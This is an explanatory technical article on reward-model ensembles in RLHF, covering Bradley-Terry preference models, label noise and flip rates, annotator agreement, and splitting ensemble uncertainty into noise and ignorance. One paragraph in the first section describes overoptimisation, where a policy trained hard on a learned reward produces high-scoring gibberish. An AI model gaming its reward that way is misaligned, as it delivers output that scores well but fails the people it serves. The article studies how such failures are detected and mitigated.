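# Reward-model ensembles as uncertainty estimates under noisy preference labels

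## What is a reward-model ensemble, and what should its disagreement mean?

A reward-model ensemble is a set of neural networks, called members, that are each trained to score a language model's outputs by how much people would like them. The members train on largely the same data but still give somewhat different scores. The spread of their scores on a given input is the ensemble's disagreement, which researchers use to estimate how far to trust the scores for that input.

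Such ensembles are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on human judgments. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the process into three steps. Developers train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and train a reward model on them, and finally optimise the language model against that reward model. Today they combine RLHF with other training, notably reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. RLHF mostly contributes style, along with other qualities that people recognise but find hard to write as rules.

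Reward models are trained on preference comparisons, labels that record which of two outputs for the same prompt a person (or another model) preferred. Choosing the better of two summaries is usually easier than writing a good one, but the labels still take a lot of work to collect. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) estimates that 100,000 comparisons would take over four years of full-time work, at five minutes each.

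### From comparisons to a reward

A reward model usually starts as a copy of a pretrained language model. Developers replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. To connect that number to the labels they need an assumption about how rewards turn into choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two outputs to the same prompt, and Δ for r(A) − r(B). Then

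p(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)),

where σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points 0.88.

Training looks for the rewards that make the observed labels most probable. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(preferred output) − r(other output)),

which is the binary cross-entropy between the predicted probability and the label. Suppose the model puts A two points ahead of B. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.13; if the annotator chose B, it is 2.13, and the next update narrows the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences enter the formula, so adding five points to every reward leaves every prediction and every loss unchanged. That becomes a nuisance once there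 are several members to compare.

Developers then train a model, called the policy, to produce high-scoring outputs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the usual objective as the expected reward minus τ times a KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. This KL penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model, and τ sets its strength. The objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of an output is proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(r/τ), where r is the output's reward.

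The exponential magnifies errors in the reward. If the reward model overrates one output by a single point and τ is 0.5, that output becomes more than seven times as likely, relative to the alternatives, as it should be. An ordinary classifier's mistake on a rare input matters only when that input turns up, whereas training moves a policy towards the outputs that the reward model overrates. Gleave and Irving mention an earlier system that, without a KL penalty, ended up producing high-scoring gibberish. This is an example of overoptimisation, which means training a policy so hard on a learned reward that its true quality falls while the learned reward still rises.

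### Noise and ignorance

A warning that the reward model is uncertain about an output would therefore be useful. The predicted probability is not enough on its own, because a prediction of 0.5 can arise in two different ways.

A coin known to be fair has a 0.5 probability of landing heads on the next toss. So does a coin of unknown bias, if every bias is equally plausible. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, the estimate for the fair coin stays at 0.5, as it would after any number of tosses, while the standard Bayesian calculation moves the estimate for the other coin to 0.75. After a thousand tosses with 500 heads, the second coin's estimate is back at 0.5, but its standard deviation has fallen from 0.29 before any tosses to about 0.016.

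Aleatoric uncertainty, or noise, is the uncertainty about a coin toss that remains however many tosses one has watched. Epistemic uncertainty, or ignorance, is uncertainty about the probability of heads, which more data would reduce. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, borrow an example from weather forecasting in which a forecaster may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50%, or may offer 20% as a best guess from very little data.

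Preference comparisons involve both kinds of uncertainty, one from annotator disagreement and the other from missing training data. Two competent summaries of a news story may split annotators evenly, and collecting more labels won't make the next one easier to predict. A reward model may also assign a preference probability of 0.5 to two answers about maritime insurance because its training data contained nothing similar, even though nine in ten specialists would pick the same answer. Collecting more labels would help in that case.

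*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that the machine-learning literature uses the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several incompatible quantities. Whether uncertainty is irreducible also depends on what the model receives as input. In an example from Hüllermeier and Waegeman, two overlapping classes become perfectly separable once the learner has a second feature. Similarly, some of the noise in preference labels would become predictable if the reward model also received the annotator's identity. From here on, "noise" means what remains when the number of labels grows but the description of the comparison stays fixed.

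### How to build an ensemble

The case for using an ensemble to measure ignorance is that finite data can leave the answer open. Gleave and Irving note that several settings of a network's weights usually make similar predictions on the training set but may disagree on new inputs. An ensemble is a small sample of such settings, so its members should agree where the labels determine the answer and can differ elsewhere.

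Three ensemble members might each give A a 0.5 probability of beating B, then give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for another pair. The average is 0.5 both times, but the members agree on the first pair and disagree widely on the second. If disagreement measures ignorance, the first pair resembles a fair coin and the second a coin of unknown bias, though splitting total uncertainty into these two parts has its own mathematical difficulties. This interpretation fits the Bradley-Terry model well. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods from ETH Zurich, points out that under the standard assumptions the true reward is a fixed function and only the label is random. Any spread in the members' rewards should then reflect ignorance.

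*Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compares the three main ways researchers build ensemble members. Here, K is the number of members, M is the number of weights in the language model, and L is the number of weights in its final layer.

The simplest way to build an ensemble is to train K full copies of the reward model, each with its own random seed and sometimes its own resample of the labels. This takes K(M + L) weights, all of which must be in memory whenever the ensemble scores an output. For that reason, Zhang and colleagues could not run even three full copies during reinforcement learning.

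In a much smaller design, all members share one network and each has its own small output layer, or head, for a total of M + KL weights. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) describes ten heads on a frozen language model of about two billion weights. The heads have 20,480 trainable weights in total, and the ensemble takes up about 9 GB on disk, where ten full copies would need roughly 90 GB. However, the members vary less than separate networks would, because the heads all work from the same internal representation of the text.

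A compromise is to give each member its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a network without retraining it, as well as its own head. This takes M + KL + KA weights, where A is the size of one adapter. The members can still be too similar. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found that plain adapter ensembles gave unsatisfactory uncertainty estimates, attributed this to a lack of diversity, and added a loss term that pushes the adapters apart.

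In Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiments, adapters did as well as full copies when the ensemble was used to pick the best of many sampled outputs, and did best in reinforcement learning. Those experiments scored the resulting text and did not examine the uncertainty estimates. *RewardUQ* examined the estimates and found that no construction was best in every setting. Small heads on a frozen network did markedly better when the network had already been tuned as a reward model, but did worse than adapters on a generic language model. The choice of starting network seems to matter at least as much as the choice of ensemble.

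An ensemble's disagreement can be measured on rewards or on preference probabilities. *RewardUQ* takes the standard deviation of the members' rewards for a single output, while Gleave and Irving take the variance of the members' probabilities that one output beats the other. These measures can give very different results. If one of two members gives every output five points more than the other member does, their probabilities are identical, but their rewards for any single output have a standard deviation of about 3.5. This spread is meaningless because adding a constant to all of a member's rewards doesn't change its comparisons. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the loss that centres each member's rewards around zero, and notes that practitioners often overlook this step.

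### What people use disagreement for

One use of ensemble disagreement is active learning, which means choosing which data to label. When developers have many unlabelled pairs and a limited budget, they send annotators the pairs on which the members disagree most, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017 for simulated robots and Atari games.

The other use is pessimism, lowering an output's reward when the reward estimate is uncertain. A common rule replaces the reward with the members' mean minus β times their standard deviation, where the developer sets β. For example, if one output has a mean reward of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and another has 1.5 and 0.2, then with β = 1 their adjusted rewards are 0.5 and 1.3, so training favours the second output despite its lower mean. If overrated outputs are also the ones on which members' scores differ, the penalty removes the training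 incentive to produce them.

Both uses go wrong if disagreement reflects label noise. Active learning would then spend the labeling budget on near-ties, where another label adds little information, and pessimism would lower the scores of outputs simply because people's tastes differ.

### Three tests of sound disagreement

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, a set of university lecture notes (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), explains that repeated labels from several people can reveal how noisy a comparison is, but that epistemic uncertainty, the model's ignorance, depends on the model and has no ground-truth labels. We can still check whether an estimate of it behaves as ignorance should.

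Disagreement should be larger where the reward model is wrong. For ordinary classifiers, Valdenegro-Toro says that correct predictions should have low uncertainty and incorrect ones high uncertainty, and that the less the two groups overlap, the better the estimate. For preferences, the error that counts is the distance between the predicted probability and the true one. If 70% of people prefer A, a model that predicts 0.7 is exactly right, even though 30% of the labels will contradict it. Measuring this error requires repeated labels or an artificial labeller with known probabilities. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* objects to tying a model's subjective uncertainty to measures such as accuracy at all. The objection is fair as a matter of definition, because a learner can have good reason to be confident and still be mistaken. But a penalty based on disagreement only helps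 if it falls on the reward model's mistakes, so this application still needs disagreement to track error.

Disagreement should also shrink as relevant labels accumulate. Ten thousand comparisons of cookery answers may not reduce disagreement about maritime insurance. The decrease should hold on average and over many labels, but a single label can increase disagreement. For example, someone who starts out considering all biases of a coin equally likely and sees eight tails in a row should become less sure of the bias if the next toss is a head. The standard deviation of their estimate rises from 0.09 to 0.11. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) tests for the decrease by retraining classifiers on 1% to 100% of a dataset. The estimate of ignorance should fall as the training set grows, while the estimate of noise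 should stay level.

An ensemble could meet both requirements and still fail to distinguish noise from ignorance. De Jong and colleagues prove that total uncertainty, the sum of noise and ignorance, rises and falls with each of its parts, so it can pass any test that examines one part at a time. The remaining requirement is therefore that disagreement should not make a noisy comparison look unfamiliar. To test this, they keep the inputs fixed and shuffle a growing share of the training labels, from none to all. The noise estimate should rise while the ignorance estimate stays roughly constant. Across their image, tabular and brain-signal datasets, none of the methods they compared, including ensembles, fully separated the two.

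Label noise slows learning, so some extra disagreement on noisy comparisons is legitimate while labels are few. For example, after 100 tosses, the estimated probability of heads has a standard error of 0.05 for a fair coin, but about 0.02 for a coin that lands heads 95% of the time. The extra disagreement becomes a fault if it persists on near-ties when the training data already contain many similar labels.

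## How does a Bradley-Terry model represent noisy labels?

Suppose 100 annotators compare the same two outputs and 70 of them prefer A. A single Bradley-Terry model can represent this split exactly. During training, each vote for A pushes the reward gap Δ up in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), and each vote for B pushes it down in proportion to σ(Δ). These effects cancel when 70 × (1 − σ(Δ)) = 30 × σ(Δ), which gives σ(Δ) = 0.7, or Δ = ln(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85. This is the maximum-likelihood fit, and its average loss of 0.61 is the minimum. A model that put A two points ahead would predict a 0.88 probability that an annotator prefers A and have an average loss of 0.73.

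A Bradley-Terry model represents label noise as a predicted probability between 0 and 1, while the rewards stay fixed numbers. *RewardUQ* describes this as the standard assumption. Some other models add noise to the reward itself, which pulls their predictions towards 0.5. If the standard assumption holds, a 70–30 split in the labels should not by itself make the members of an ensemble disagree, because each should learn the same reward gap of 0.85 given enough labels.

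*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) derives the Bradley-Terry model from assumptions about annotators. It assumes that every output has a fixed utility, and that each annotator misjudges it by some personal bias, then picks whichever output looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases on two outputs, A and B, follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who prefer A is exactly σ(Δ), where Δ is A's utility minus B's. A Gaussian distribution would give the Thurstone model, which has a similar curve.

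On this account, a label is random only because the annotator was chosen at random, and the same person would always give the same answer. Real annotators are less consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 10 participants repeat some of their comparisons after three days, and they chose the same side in 68.0% of 75 cases. This small test suggests that a good part of the randomness comes from annotators' own inconsistency, as well as from differences between them. The Bradley-Terry formula is the same either way, so the predicted probability cannot be used to tell which kind of randomness is present.

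### What a prediction of 0.5 can mean

A predicted preference probability of 0.5 is the most ambiguous because it can have several causes. The two outputs may be equally good, so that every annotator hesitates. Half the annotators may firmly prefer A and the other half B, for instance because some want short answers and others want long ones. The annotators may also be clicking at random on a pair where one output is clearly better. Or the reward model may not have been trained on anything similar and may score both outputs alike by default.

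Of the four cases, only the untrained model predicts 0.5 because it lacks labels. More labels of the same kind would change its prediction but leave the other three at 0.5. Careless labelling is harder to classify, because better labels would help even though more of the same would not.

A comparison can be hard because the outputs are close in value, or because the difference between them is large but difficult to notice. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) adds the second case, which matters for safety. In a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice, log(p/(1 − p)), equal Δ. In Xing's model, they equal a default bias plus the annotator's attention times the true reward difference. Suppose one of two medical answers contains a wrong dose in its fourth paragraph. If the true gap is 3, attention is 0.05 and there is no default bias, the log-odds are 0.15 and about 54% of annotators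 pick the correct answer. Two answers with a true gap of 0.15, read with full attention, would produce the same split.

A Bradley-Terry model learns a gap of 0.15 in both cases. With enough labels, every member of an ensemble would learn that gap, so their agreement would not reveal the wrong dose. Low attention also makes labels less informative. Xing shows that when attention falls tenfold, it takes about a hundred times as many labels to establish which output is better.

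### When labels flip at a constant rate

In a Bradley-Terry model, the probability of a wrong label depends on the reward gap between the two outputs. When the rewards are equal, either output is equally likely to be preferred, and errors become rare as the gap grows. At a gap of five points, fewer than one label in a hundred should favour the worse output. The model does not account for mistakes such as misreading the instructions or pressing the wrong button, which also happen on easy comparisons.

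Suppose each label flips with a fixed probability ε, whatever the outputs. *Inducing Robustness in a 2 Dimensional Direct Preference Optimization Paradigm* (2025) writes the resulting probability of a label for A as (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + εσ(−Δ), which simplifies to

p = ε + (1 − 2ε)σ(Δ).

With ε = 0.25, this probability stays between 0.25 and 0.75 however large the gap becomes. Researchers who simulate annotators often include both kinds of error. *Reinforcement Learning from Diverse Human Preferences* (Xue, An and colleagues, 2023) simulates annotators with separate settings for randomness that fades as the gap grows and for constant flips at rates of up to 20%.

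With a single pair of outputs, a Bradley-Terry model can fit labels that flip at a constant rate. It represents a 75% preference as a reward gap of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. With three outputs, it may not be able to fit every pair. Suppose that everyone prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, and that 25% of the labels for each pair then flip, so each pair shows a 75% preference. To match the labels for A over B and B over C, the model must place A 1.10 above B and B 1.10 above C. This puts A 2.20 above C, so the model predicts a 90% preference for A over C, but the labels show 75%.

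Xing's general test for this problem is to add up the log-odds around a cycle of comparisons, from A to B, B to C and C back to A. Bradley-Terry rewards that match the labels exist only if the total is zero for every cycle, and here it is 1.10 + 1.10 − 1.10 = 1.10. A larger network would not help, because it would still give each output one number and the formula would still use only the differences between those numbers.

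Training settles on a compromise. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best fit spaces the outputs evenly, at a distance d, and satisfies

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.5.

The solution is d ≈ 0.76, so the model predicts about 0.68 for A against B and for B against C, and about 0.82 for A against C. Each prediction is off by about 0.07.

More data cannot fix this. The likelihood has a single maximum, so with unlimited labels every ensemble member would converge on the same rewards. Their disagreement would fall to zero, but they would all share the errors of the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) deliberately makes a similar compromise. Where the Bradley-Terry model is false, it uses the scores whose differences are closest to the observed log-odds as a summary. That method gives d = 0.73 here, close to the maximum-likelihood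 answer.

The fitted model ranks A, B and C correctly in this example, but Xing gives another in which it does not. Suppose about 60% of labels rank A above B, 60% rank A above C, and 88% rank B above C. A really is best and C worst, so the majority is right about every pair. Yet the fitted model ranks B above A, because B's large win over C raises B's reward by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it. Xing also found cycles in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, that were larger than sampling noise could explain.

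Many preference datasets compare each output only once, so they would never show a cycle. The misfit remains because a network has to score similar outputs similarly across thousands of prompts, and its rewards must therefore fit both slight and obvious differences in quality.

### Building errors into the model

A Bradley-Terry model can account for flipped labels by including them in the predicted probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues did this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where they trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, reasoning that people sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious. Half of all random answers are correct by luck, so this amounts to a flip rate of 5%, and the loss uses 0.05 + 0.9σ(Δ) in place of σ(Δ). The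 predicted chance of a wrong label therefore never falls below 5%.

A floor of 0.25 lets the model fit the three-output example. If neighbouring outputs are four points apart, the corrected model predicts 0.74 for neighbours and 0.75 for A against C, which almost exactly matches the labels. Wider gaps fit even better, so developers need something else, such as a penalty on large weights, to keep the rewards from growing without limit.

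The correction also limits how much any one label can affect the rewards. Suppose the model scores A ten points above B and the annotator chooses B. Without the floor, the loss is about 10 and its gradient with respect to the rewards is near its maximum. With a 5% floor, the loss cannot exceed about 3 and the gradient is almost zero. This helps if the label was a slip, but if the reward model was wrong, its confident mistake becomes hard to correct.

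*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another correction, for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the loss on each comparison with

[(1 − ε) × loss with the label as given − ε × loss with the label reversed] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random flips, this corrected loss equals the loss on clean labels, but it is more sensitive to chance. At a flip rate of ε = 0.1, the loss on the observed label has a weight of 1.125 and the loss on the opposite label has a weight of −0.125. At ε = 0.4 the weights are 3 and −2, which magnifies random variation in a small sample. At ε = 0.5 the formula divides by zero, which is appropriate because the labels then contain no information.

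Both corrections need a value for the flip rate ε. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes in its theory that the learner knows ε, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation, testing candidate values on held-out labels. Labels that favor one output 75% of the time on a single pair can't determine ε, because they could reflect a preference that is always for that output with 25% of labels flipped, or a weaker preference with no flips. Estimating ε requires labels on many pairs with different reward gaps, and the most important evidence is how often labels are wrong when the better output is obvious.

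The flip rate may not be constant either. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) lets it depend on the content of the pair, and *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different rates in the two directions. If 10% of labels for A flip to B and 30% of labels for B flip to A, a tie looks like a 60% preference for A. Annotators who tend to favour one position on the screen could cause this. In an NVIDIA dataset described in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, although stronger models may have written more of the second responses.

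If the model lets errors vary more freely from pair to pair, more sets of rewards fit the same labels. Xing proves that if every pair can have its own default bias, any set of rewards fits the data perfectly. Neither a larger network nor more labels of the same kind can then help distinguish the correct rewards from the others.

### One label per comparison

The examples so far used many labels for each pair, but reward models often train on just one. Researchers call such a label hard because it records only that A won, not how close the decision was. When A wins, the loss −log σ(Δ) keeps falling as the gap Δ grows, so the best fit to that comparison alone is an infinite gap.

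The network also has to fit other comparisons, which limits how confident it can be about any one label. If 30% of similar pairs went the other way and the network cannot tell the pairs apart, its best prediction is still 0.7. But a network with billions of weights can learn to recognise individual comparisons. It can then memorise every label, including the flipped ones, and become overconfident, predicting each label with near certainty.

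Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, show how much harm one label can do. Their example has three options with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of the first two options, but only one of the first and third. The third option has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above the first, and a policy that maximises the learned reward will always choose it.

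Reward models for language show the same tendency. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model, says that reward models memorised heavily and that their performance collapsed on a second epoch (a second pass through the same data). Early stopping helps because it limits this memorisation. During the first epoch every label is new, so the network can predict it well only by using patterns from other comparisons. In later epochs it can also lower the loss by memorising the labels.

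Soft labels stop the loss from pushing the gap towards infinity. With a target of t instead of a hard label, the loss is smallest at a finite gap, Δ = ln(t/(1 − t)). Cohere used 0.999 for its most reliable pairs, which corresponds to a gap of 6.9, and 0.5 for ties. It also used an ensemble of reward models to relabel about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, and trained on them for one epoch before moving to about 350,000 better ones. Zhu and colleagues instead move the labels towards the model's own predictions in each epoch. With this method, the model still learns the true frequencies for pairs with many comparisons, but a pair compared only once has little effect on it.

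However, the reliability of a soft label depends on its source. If 70 of 100 people chose A, a target of 0.7 records real noise. If the target comes from an ensemble of other reward models, a value near 0.5 may mean that they had learned that the outputs were tied or that they had not learned which one people prefer. A model trained on that target will treat the pair as a tie in both cases, so it will represent the ensemble's lack of knowledge as label noise.

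Developers can also correct overconfidence after training. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) sorts a model's predictions into bins and uses labelled data to adjust each bin's probability to match the observed frequency. This improves calibration on average, but a real tie and an unfamiliar pair in the same bin receive the same corrected probability.

Estimates of how many labels are wrong vary widely between datasets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a tool for finding suspicious labels on five public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% of HelpSteer and 6.1% of UltraFeedback, but 39% of HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 collection of chatbot comparisons) and 48% of SHP (preferences from online forums). The SHP figure probably overstates the share of mistaken labels, because Pan and colleagues assume that each output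 has one true score, so ordinary differences of opinion can count as errors. Their training method leaves out labels that conflict with those of similar examples, which removes mistakes but could also remove minority views.

Randomly flipping preference labels shrinks a reward model's reward gaps but at first does little damage to its ranking. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, swapped between 0% and 50% of the labels in HH-RLHF before training. The average reward gap halved at about 16% swapped labels for a model with 86 million parameters, and at about 33% for one with 2 billion. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

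A Bradley-Terry model should produce some shrinkage in the gap when labels are noisy, though Wu treats it as hidden damage. If 90% of clean labels favour A, randomly flipping 16% of labels reduces that to 77%, and the fitted gap drops from 2.2 to 1.2 with A still ahead. The shrinkage does matter in reinforcement learning, where halving every reward has the same effect as doubling τ, the strength of the KL penalty. Errors concentrated on close comparisons did far more harm. When Wu reversed every label in the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the reward signal almost disappeared, though such a consistent reversal is a bias rather than noise.

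Label noise is less harmful when it follows the Bradley-Terry model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from such a model, and 33.6% of them differed from the noiseless answer. The scaling trend found with clean labels persisted, though with a slightly looser fit, and the paper suggests that the noise would average out with more comparisons.

### How often do annotators agree?

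In the repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, agreement was 68% overall, but only 58.6% where participants had first called one response slightly better. If each answer is an independent draw that favours response A with Bradley-Terry probability p, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 68% then corresponds to p = 0.8, and 58.6% to p ≈ 0.71, close to the 70–30 split from the start of this section.

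But agreement would also be 68% if 36% of comparisons were never in doubt and the other 64% were coin tosses. An overall agreement rate measures the average amount of noise but does not show which comparisons are noisy.

Agreement between people varies with the task and the instructions. In *TaP* (2025), human annotators agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples, compared with 60% to 75% in earlier work. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025) told annotators to concentrate on major errors and omissions, and the share of comparisons without disagreement rose from 63% to 75%. Some apparently irreducible noise therefore came from unclear instructions. HH-RLHF is much noisier. Wu's participants matched its existing labels only 56.1% of the time, and the dataset's own researchers and annotators had agreed 63% of the time. Better instructions have limits, though, because some preferences in *Skywork-Reward-V2*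 (2025) remained ill-defined or far from universal even under a structured procedure.

Agreement is much higher in some recent datasets, partly because their creators removed contested comparisons. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for 40,476 comparisons, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They calculated it after keeping the three most similar annotations for each comparison and discarding comparisons where even those three differed widely. In the older HelpSteer2 data, the same filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.843. It rose to 0.878 when Wang and colleagues also excluded comparisons whose average preference rounded to zero, which made up 22% of the samples. *Omni-Reward* (2025) dropped 15% of its samples because annotators reached no consensus.

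This filtering changes what a reward model can learn about noise. HelpSteer2 annotators chose a whole number from −3 to 3, excluding zero. The filter drops a comparison if its three closest annotations span more than two points, so annotations that favor different responses can pass only if they are −1 and 1. Those comparisons are also removed because their average rounds to zero. In every remaining comparison, all three annotations favor the same response. The reward model therefore isn't trained on any recorded 60–40 splits, and it has little experience with near-ties because the developers removed them. If an ensemble disagreed about such a pair, the disagreement could reflect this lack of training data even though the responses were tied.

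### When does the Bradley-Terry model suit reward modelling?

Statisticians developed the Bradley-Terry model for contests in which the same players meet many times, as chatbots do in Chatbot Arena. In the data that Sun and colleagues cite, 130 chatbots took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 each. In reward modelling, by contrast, a set of N outputs typically comes with only N/2 comparisons, while estimating N separate scores takes on the order of N log N.

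The approach can still work because a reward model learns a function from a text's features to its reward instead of estimating each score separately, so one comparison also provides information about similar outputs. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network trained this way approaches the true reward differences if the true reward is smooth and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. The guarantee is weakest for pairs in which one output is strongly preferred, because an error in the preference probability p produces an error in the reward difference roughly 1/(p(1 − p)) times as large. An error of 0.005 in p shifts the reward difference by about 0.02 when p is 0.5, but by about 0.5 when p is 0.99.

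They also argue that developers may not need accurate probabilities, because a reward model only has to rank outputs correctly to choose the best one. An ordinary classifier can therefore replace the Bradley-Terry model. It takes one output at a time and predicts whether that output won its comparison, and the predicted log-odds of winning serve as the reward.

Sun and colleagues compared Bradley-Terry models with classifiers in more than 12,000 runs, using existing reward models as artificial annotators with error rates from 5% to 38%. They judged each trained model by the quality of the output it picked from 500 candidates. The Bradley-Terry model did better when fewer than about 10% of labels were wrong, but classifiers lost less quality as errors increased. The annotators labeled a pair correctly with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the reward gap and β sets their reliability, so they made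 fewer mistakes on wider gaps. This is a Bradley-Terry model with rescaled rewards, so the classifiers' advantage must come from how the two methods learn from limited data. The experiment doesn't show how they compare when labels flip at a constant rate.

Ranking outputs correctly is also not enough for how an ensemble is used. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty depends on the size of the rewards through the factor e^(r/τ), and any measure of disagreement between members also depends on reward size. Two members can rank every output identically while one gives A a 0.6 probability of beating B and the other gives it 0.99.

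## How is an ensemble's uncertainty divided into noise and ignorance?

Member k of an ensemble predicts a probability p_k that an annotator will prefer A to B, and p̄ is the average of these predictions over all K members. The uncertainty in p̄ is the uncertainty you would have about a label drawn from the prediction of a randomly picked member. Part of it comes from not knowing which member was picked, and this part counts as ignorance. The part that would remain, on average, if you knew the member counts as noise.

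Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, give two formulas for this split. The simpler one uses variance. Score the label as 1 if the annotator chooses A and 0 otherwise. Its total variance is p̄(1 − p̄), and

p̄(1 − p̄) = variance of p_k across members + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

The variance across members is the ignorance term, and the average of the members' own variances is the noise term.

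The more common formula uses entropy, h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which measures how unpredictable a label is. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 at a probability of 0.5. Its unit is the nat, which goes with natural logarithms. The split is

h(p̄) = [h(p̄) − average of h(p_k)] + average of h(p_k).

The members' average entropy is the noise term. The difference in brackets is the ignorance term, known as the mutual information between the label and the model's parameters.

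Two ensembles can both predict 0.5 on average but have very different shares of noise and ignorance. If every member predicts 0.5, the average entropy is 0.693 nats, the same as the total, so all the uncertainty is noise. If half the members predict 0.05 and half predict 0.95, each member's entropy is only about 0.20 nats, so about 0.20 nats of the total is noise and 0.49 is ignorance. The divided ensemble's uncertainty is also mostly ignorance under the variance formula. Noise makes up 19% of its total variance, compared with 29% of its total entropy.

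Mutual information also measures how much we would learn from a label. In the divided ensemble, one vote for A raises the weight on the members that predicted 0.95 from 50% to 95%, by Bayes' rule. In the unanimous ensemble, a vote leaves the weights unchanged. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, used this equivalence to choose which data to label, because calculating the uncertainty in a model's parameters directly is usually impractical, while the entropy of a two-way choice is easy to calculate. They called the method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD) and extended it to preferences by treating each comparison as a yes-or-no classification. Some developers also use the average entropy by itself to filter out comparisons that are too noisy to be worth labelling.

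*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* shows that the choice between variance and entropy can be based on how predictions are scored. Squared error leads to variance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. Reward models are trained with logarithmic loss, so entropy is the natural choice.

Depeweg and colleagues tested the entropy split on small artificial problems where they knew the noise. In one, they sampled 750 points unevenly along a line and varied the noise strength along it. The ignorance term was highest where data were scarce, as it should be, while total uncertainty did not identify those regions. They used Bayesian neural networks, which learn a probability distribution over their weights, and the result depended on how well they approximated that distribution. Their preferred approximation gave a split similar to that of a reference method that needed much more computation,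 but two other approximations did not.

### Why the spread of rewards can mislead

Both formulas work with probabilities, but many reward-model ensembles use the spread of the members' rewards. Under the standard Bradley-Terry assumption, that whole spread counts as ignorance, so any other source of spread will look like ignorance.

One such source is the constant that Bradley-Terry training leaves undetermined. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt. Subtracting one overall average from each member's rewards is therefore not enough to remove it.

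Suppose one member gives two answers rewards of 3 and 1, and another gives them −2 and −4. Both predict a 0.88 preference for the first answer, so the spread in their rewards doesn't reflect any disagreement about the preference. It still widens the range of preference probabilities if developers calculate that range from it. *RewardUQ* calculates such a range by taking each answer's mean reward plus or minus β standard deviations, then finding the largest and smallest gaps between the two answers' rewards that these bounds allow. For these uncentred rewards and β = 1, the range would run from 0.006 to 0.9999, even though the members agree exactly. Taking the lowest reward across members would not help either, because it would use only the second member's rewards. This is why Eisenstein and colleagues call minimums and medians of uncentred rewards meaningless.

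The centring term in *RewardUQ*'s loss comes from their paper. For each comparison, it is

γ × (r(preferred output) + r(other output))².

For a gap of 2, this term is smallest when the rewards are 1 and −1. Both members in the example would move towards those values, and the false disagreement would disappear. But the weight γ has to be small. Suppose a prompt has three answers with rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and annotators compare only neighbouring answers, so the rewards in the two pairs sum to 2 and −2. A penalty strong enough to bring both sums to zero would give the best and worst answers the same reward.

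The term also applies only to training prompts, so the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. A safer measure is the spread, across members, of the difference in reward between two outputs to the same prompt, because subtracting the rewards cancels each member's constant.

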